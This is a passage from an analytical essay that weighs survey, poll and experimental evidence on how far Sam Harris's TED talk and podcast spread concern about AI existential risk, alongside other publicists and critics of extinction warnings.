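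Tyson did not mention Harris in 2026, and he had heard from several other people by then. Soares had spent the evening making the case beside him, and Tyson told the audience that he had interviewed Hinton on his own podcast, StarTalk. The podcast has also featured a critic of such predictions, the science writer Adam Becker, in *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. The technology had changed too. A speaker at the 2026 debate, evidently Soares although the transcript names Schmidt, recalled that people used to assure him nobody would be dumb enough to put such an AI on the internet. Harris can take credit for Tyson's change of mind in 2018, but it seems to have faded by 2023, and Tyson's firmer view in 2026 had more immediate causes.

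### Recruits to effective altruism

Tyson's case shows that an episode could persuade someone, but not how often this happened. The largest body of evidence on what Harris's listeners went on to do comes from effective altruism. The *EA Survey 2020*, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, asked members of the movement where they had first heard of it, and 1,912 people answered. Among those who got involved in 2020, 15.2 per cent had first heard of it on a podcast. Where people added details that identified the podcast, 59 per cent named Harris.

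Together, the two percentages suggest that Harris introduced about 9 per cent of that year's newcomers, if the people who gave no details had heard much the same podcasts as those who did. Another 17.1 per cent came through somebody they knew, and 16.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that is itself part of the movement. Nine more people chose "other" and named Harris, while 28 named the philosopher Peter Singer.

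Harris's share of the podcast answers was slightly higher in the 2022 survey, at 62.6 per cent. That was about 144 people, or roughly 4 per cent of the more than 3,500 respondents. Men made up 87 per cent of this group, and its median age was 28. A little over half counted as highly engaged in the movement, so many had done more than listen to an episode and read a website.

The surveys may understate Harris's influence. People who have only dabbled in effective altruism rarely fill in a long questionnaire, and Rethink Priorities found that less engaged members were more likely to have come through podcasts. 80,000 Hours also had an advantage over Harris, because a quarter of the 2020 respondents reached the survey through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded them, the share of respondents who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8 per cent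 to about 8. Comparisons between people who joined in different years are also uncertain, since some who joined earlier may have left before the survey.

A larger difficulty is that people can join effective altruism without coming to believe that AI is dangerous. Many members care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare. In 2020 Harris interviewed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and publicly signed the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income to effective charities. His company also made a pledge. People inside the movement attributed much of that year's rise in podcast recruits to these events. In the comments on one of the surveys, people who had come through podcasts mentioned MacAskill far more often than any of Harris's guests on AI. Some of these recruits may have come to worry about AI later, but by then others in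 the movement, and not only Harris, could have persuaded them.

Podcasts came up much less often in a survey of people closer to AI risk. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, surveyed about 217 people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and includes much of the work on AI risk. About 2 per cent, or four or five people, said a podcast had introduced them to effective altruism or related ideas. The figure was about 7 per cent among all respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, whatever year they had joined.

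Open Philanthropy attributed the difference to how it had chosen its sample. Its advisers suggested promising people they had noticed since 2017, who had typically heard of the ideas two to four years before being noticed. The median respondent first met the ideas in 2015, the year Harris published his essay on AI and a year before his TED talk. Someone who discovered effective altruism through the pledge episode in 2020 had almost no chance of being in the sample. In the EA Survey, only 3 per cent of those who had joined before 2017 had come through a podcast.

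The timing does not explain everything. A person who heard Harris's TED talk in 2016 or his conversation with Tegmark in 2017 could have come to an adviser's notice by 2020, but hardly anyone in the sample described a route like that. Harris's early work on AI therefore seems to have seldom introduced future specialists to the subject. But Open Philanthropy asked only about first contact. A student who read Bostrom in 2014, was unconvinced, and took the matter seriously after hearing Harris two years later would have been counted under Bostrom.

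### Experiments on similar material

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to inform the public about existential risks, twice tested whether arguments change people's minds by questioning the same people before and after they heard one. In December 2022 it recruited 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, divided them into ten groups of 50, and gave each group one article or video. In April 2023 it repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items.

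Participants first listed, in order, the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and estimated the percentage chance that AI would do so. They then read or watched the item and answered again. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if they added AI to their list or moved it up. Because participants named the dangers themselves, their first answers also measured unprompted awareness, the share of people who name AI without any hint. This share was higher among the new participants in the second study than among participants in the first.

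In the first study, awareness rose in 40 per cent of participants on average. The share ranged from 26 per cent for the least effective item to 64 per cent for the most effective. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. In the second study, the Observatory also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The results below are from that study, for items that illustrate the range.

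| Item (April 2023) | Awareness raised | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| Yudkowsky's article in *Time* | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Harris did not feature in any of the fourteen items that the Observatory listed from the two studies, but at least three of his guests did. Russell, Yudkowsky and Gary Marcus each raised awareness in nearly half of the people who saw or read them, and Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction. If a few minutes of any of them could have that effect, an hour or two with Harris could plausibly have done as much. Longer items tended to work slightly better, but the Observatory had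 too few items to be sure, and none came close to the length of a podcast. It named podcasts among the formats that still needed testing.

The results also look stronger than they are. With 50 people per item, the gap between *The Economist* and CNN in the awareness column is two people. The awareness measure counted everyone who moved AI up the list but did not subtract those who moved it down. The Observatory had no comparison group that read about something else. Someone who has just read an article about AI killing everyone is likely to write "AI" when asked to list three things that might do so, whether or not the article was convincing. The rise in the percentages is better evidence because it includes people whose estimates fell, but it too could reflect what participants had just read rather than a change of mind. The Observatory measured the effect only immediately afterward. It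 cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but did not question its own participants again.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, showed written arguments to members of the American public. On average, people rated every argument between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was, even one included as a control. The arguments that raised their estimates of doom most were about human affairs getting out of hand, for instance through catastrophic tools or speed. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which are closer to Harris's ant analogy, ranked below those, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the AI Impacts post pointed out that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect. Harris's TED audience, which heard him alone, may therefore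 have moved further than it would have if a critic had answered him.

An audience at Harvard did hear some objections on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that he and Yudkowsky had discussed with Harris six months earlier. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised doubts he had collected from colleagues, such as whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. The format resembled one of Harris's podcasts, with a sympathetic but questioning host and about an hour of talk.

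Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reported how 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended answered identical questions before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before.

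Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average rise was 12 points, compared with 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to establish a trend. If Harris's listeners behaved in the same way, he would have changed the most minds in 2016 and 2017, when the subject was new to most of them, and fewer with each later episode.

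The audience was far from typical, however. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they already put the danger at about even odds. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, the median was 5 per cent. Half of the Harvard audience did not complete both questionnaires, so the comparison leaves them out. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just applauded, even though their answers were anonymous. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledged the self-selection, missing answers and social pressure. Like the Observatory, they did not check whether the change lasted.

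Higher estimates do not necessarily lead to action either. Before the Harvard event, 93 per cent of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96 per cent did. The message seems to appeal much less to people outside such audiences. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Harris had complained at TED that he could not feel the right emotion about the danger even as he described it, and on this evidence most of the public has the same difficulty.

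## How much did he do to make AI risk a mainstream subject?

The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed American adults in December 2022, more than six years after Harris's TED talk and at most a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 7 per cent named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The figure rose to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* adds the newest round, evidently from the summer or autumn of 2026.

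To measure this unprompted awareness, the Observatory counts the answers "robots" and "computers", but not "technology". It surveys about 300 people, so the small rise between 2023 and 2024 could be chance, but the two jumps since then are probably real. It recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A commenter on *The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication*, a summary of the Observatory's earlier experiments, warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the public. The Observatory puts little weight on the 34 per cent figure and more on the trend. It suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems misbehaving.

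The series starts too late to show what happened after the TED talk, but it does limit how much influence Harris could have had before ChatGPT. By then, everyone who had publicized the danger had together led at most 7 per cent of these people to name AI themselves. That is about 18 million people if it holds for all 260 million American adults. If each of the roughly 6.2 million views of Harris's talk had come from a different American who then named AI because of it, the talk would account for about a third of the 18 million. The true share must be much smaller, because many viewers lived elsewhere, watched twice, were already worried or stayed unconvinced. This estimate leaves out the podcast and anyone who heard the argument second-hand, as Tyson's audience did. No study seems to have measured Harris's effect separately from everyone else's.

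### Worry before the talk

Polls that mention AI in the question give a very different picture. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports telephone interviews with 1,005 American adults, held more than a year before Harris spoke at TED. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Some of this combined 44 per cent may have thought the threat unlikely, so the figure is not the share who saw AI as an existential threat.

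When Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question that January, the total had risen to 55 per cent. The two polls' margins of error do not easily explain a change that large, and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27 to 16 per cent. Harris's talk and most of his early podcasts on AI came between the two polls, but so did the release of ChatGPT, which 60 per cent of the 2023 sample had heard of.

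Within about two months, the Observatory's survey found 7 per cent of Americans naming AI as a danger, and Monmouth's found 55 per cent worried about it. The results differ mainly because Monmouth's respondents only had to agree that a danger someone had just described was worrying, while the Observatory's had to think of AI themselves and rank it above other dangers. Monmouth had also just asked whether AI should choose buildings for drones to attack or run the safety systems of nuclear plants, which may have made people gloomier.

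Respondents to the survey in the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* could list only three causes of extinction. A commenter objected that people might know the claims about AI but consider other dangers more likely. The Observatory replied that very few people have three other causes seriously in mind. Two YouGov polls support the commenter. In the first, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A follow-up found that at least four other possible causes concerned even more people. Someone who worries about all five could therefore leave AI off the Observatory's list.

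Harris cannot have caused the worry about AI that 44 per cent of Americans already had in early 2015. Publicity by other people may not have caused it either, since Monmouth found no substantial difference in worry that year between those who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and those who had heard nothing. Films are a likelier source. Harris and the others could still have given people reasons for a vague fear and made AI one of the first dangers they thought of.

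### The other publicists

Several people had already reached large audiences when Harris took up the subject. Elon Musk said at MIT in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and he later met President Obama to ask for regulation. Inverse credited such remarks with keeping the possibility of an AI apocalypse in the headlines. They also irritated researchers. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared them to putting a red cloth in front of a bull. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Earlier that autumn, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had responded at length in *The Myth Of AI* to news reports of comments by Musk and Hawking. He compared the new idea of AI to a religion.

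Musk and Hawking lent the subject their fame, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* provided the argument. Etzioni later complained about the book's influence on news coverage and its use of surveys of researchers. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the book mattered for its clear explanation rather than its survey data, and that Etzioni had missed this. In January 2015 Tim Urban explained much the same ideas to general readers in two long, illustrated essays on his blog, *Wait But Why*. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* came out in 2017, after Harris's talk, and Harris's podcast helped publicize it.

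By the spring of 2017, Harris was one of the well-known names associated with worry about AI. That spring, Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on The Technium, that audiences most often asked him whether AI would take everyone's jobs and drive humans extinct. He traced the worry partly to experts who shared it, naming Hawking, Musk, Tegmark, Harris and Bill Gates. Kelly thought they were wrong, so he had no reason to flatter Harris. Harris was also the only one of the five known mainly as a writer and podcaster.

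Harris gave the subject much more time than Musk or Hawking did. Their warnings reached most people as a sentence in a news report, with little explanation of why a machine might be dangerous. Urban's essays did explain it, but Harris's listeners could also hear him question Yudkowsky for two hours and return the following year for a different guest. Many of them had come for religion, meditation or politics. They may also have been less worried about AI to begin with than the average American, which left more of them to persuade. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 28 per cent of college graduates were worried about the threat to humanity, compared with 54 per cent of people with a high-school education or less. Harris writes books on neuroscience and moral philosophy, so his audience probably includes many graduates, though nobody seems to have published figures.

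Other broadcasters also drew on his talk. Steven Bartlett, the host of The Diary Of A CEO, told Harris in their interview that he had watched it several times that week, and opened by asking where Harris now stood. After hearing the case again, Bartlett said he could see no logical reason to refute it. The interview brought the talk's argument, by then about seven years old, to the audience of a business podcast.

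In the same interview, Harris admitted that he and others had misjudged how AI would develop. They had assumed that laboratories would grow more cautious as they approached AGI, keep the system disconnected from the internet and agonize over whether to release it. Instead, companies put their systems online, where millions of people used them and other businesses built on them. The AI-box argument had persuaded Tyson that such isolation would fail, but by 2023 the companies had skipped it and had never stopped to make the release decision that listeners had learned a good deal about.

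### Assessments of his role

Few published sources assess Harris as a popularizer. The robotics site Robohub reposted his talk in October 2016 with the brief, friendly comment "A thoughtful, long-term view". A later and more revealing source is *The Last Invention*, an eight-part podcast series about AI by the journalists Andy Mills and Matt Boll, with Gregory Warner as co-reporter. They interviewed Harris for it, and he played a preview on his own show in October 2025.

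In the Making Sense preview of *The Last Invention* (2025), Mills introduces the people who tried to warn the world. He starts with Yudkowsky, then covers Bostrom's book and Musk's speeches and meeting with Obama. Mills says most of these people made no progress at the time. That changed in the past few years, he says, when respected researchers, above all Hinton, left well-paid jobs to speak publicly. Harris appears later as a commentator, saying that the present generation has "something like a tightrope walk" to perform. Mills thus uses Harris to explain the danger but makes other people the main figures in the history.

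Harris was also modest about his own part. He told his audience that this series was better to share with friends and family than anything he had done himself. He said its makers represented both sides in a way that he didn't, because he was so in touch with one of them. Having admitted this bias, he then showed it by calling people who were not in touch with that side "fairly crazy and doctrinaire". This suggests that, although he explained the worry well to people willing to share it, he was less suited to winning over those who dismissed it.

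The harshest criticism of Harris by name comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, a chapter in a 2023 collection of essays about him. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith accused him of misleading the public with "exciting horror stories" and called this irresponsible. Their complaint is that he never asks what intelligence is before predicting that machines will have more of it. Their own answer is that intelligence lets an organism respond suitably to a new situation without training or trial and error. They then argue in three steps that no machine can do this:

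1. Brains are complex systems. Their parts change, their behaviour depends on context, and tiny differences that nobody can measure alter what they do next.
2. Mathematical models can capture only the regular, repeating patterns of such systems.
3. Every computer program is a piece of mathematics, so no program can reproduce the intelligence of a crow, let alone a person.

The third step does not follow from the first two. Nobody has to model a brain to build something that solves the problems a brain solves, just as engineers built aircraft without modelling a bird's muscles. The printer's files for the chapter date from 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. AI systems have since handled many unfamiliar problems, which Landgrebe and Smith argued they never could. The two could reply that these systems only imitate intelligence, but Harris worries about what machines can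 do, whether or not it counts as intelligence.

Their complaint about definitions is a fairer criticism of the talk than of the podcast. On AI they cited only the TED talk and a YouTube video from April 2018, but two months before that video, Harris had opened his conversation with Yudkowsky by defining intelligence. They also wanted him to discuss surveillance, manipulation by social media and state social credit systems, although they granted that he had criticized some of these.

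### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

That last complaint belongs to a wider dispute about AI risk, most of which has nothing to do with Harris. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, directed it at Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, after they called for slower AI development. She argued that talk of extinction gives such people a convenient way to avoid the harms their industry already causes. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition grew after more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so the warnings had evidently not suppressed it.

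*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Concern about these harms remained higher than concern about catastrophe throughout.

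The exception was the second experiment, in which people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of podcasts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from other problems. That could happen even if the public can worry about both, because government offices have limited staff.

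*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions that broader claim by breaking it into steps, such as that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that the hype then distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and rapid development then made people worry about extinction. This explanation also makes it hard to credit Harris with the rise in public awareness after 2022.

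Harris worried about existing AI as well as superintelligence, so he is a poor example of someone distracted from the present. When Bartlett suggested that superintelligence must be the most pressing problem, Harris answered that life might become unlivable before it arrived. He feared that people would use existing AI to produce fake journal articles and documentaries, including ones denying the Holocaust, until nobody could tell what was real online.

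### Can talk of extinction move the public to act?

Another objection is that warnings about extinction don't work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that they did worse than messages about jobs and children, and offers three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after famous researchers and company heads signed a public statement about it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

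The message test is weaker evidence against the extinction message than it sounds, because it only ranked messages against one another. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, so a message could finish last and still persuade people. The abstract says that extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

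The rise in unprompted awareness from 24 to 34 per cent came after the test, in October 2025, and shows that more people now connect AI with extinction. The Observatory says that people who do often support strong measures, such as a government-mandated pause. But supporting a measure in a survey takes little effort. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.
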